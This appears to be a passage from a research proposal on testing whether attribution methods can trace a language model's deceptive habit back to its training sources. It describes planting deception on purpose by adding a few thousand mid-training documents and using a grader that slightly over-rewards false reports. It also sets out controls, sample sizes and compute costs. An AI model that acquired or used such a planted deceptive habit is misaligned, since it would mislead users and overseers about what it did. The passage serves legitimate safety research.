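In a good test, one team could give a model a deceptive habit by making small changes at two or more stages of training, such as adding a few thousand documents in mid-training and using a grader that scores false reports slightly too high. A second team would receive the model, its data and its checkpoints, but no description of the changes. It would have to name the sources of the habit and predict how much deception would fall if the developer removed each one, and if the developer removed all of them together. The combined prediction would show whether the team understood how the sources interact.

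The developer would then change the data and rerun every later stage, since a repair in mid-training might not survive reinforcement learning. For comparison, it would make equally large changes chosen at random, and others chosen by an LLM judge. For reinforcement learning, it would also need Nautiyal's control, a ranking by gradient size alone. Each version would need several training runs, and the final tests would have to include situations that the second team had not used for its ranking.

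Measuring a rare behavior takes many conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deception from 0.1% to 0.05%, the developer would need about 47,000 conversations with each model, even with a judge that made no mistakes. Retraining would take far more compute. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the stages from SFT onward took about nine days on 1,024 processors. Running four versions of the data three times each would occupy that cluster for more than three months, and testing changes to mid-training would take longer.

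Using a smaller model would reduce the compute enough to make the test feasible, and repeating it at several sizes would show whether attribution becomes less accurate as models grow. The experiment should also include a baseline that needs less compute, in which the developer leaves out one whole dataset, teacher or grader at a time. If the baseline removes the deception just as well, a developer would have little reason to rank individual examples.
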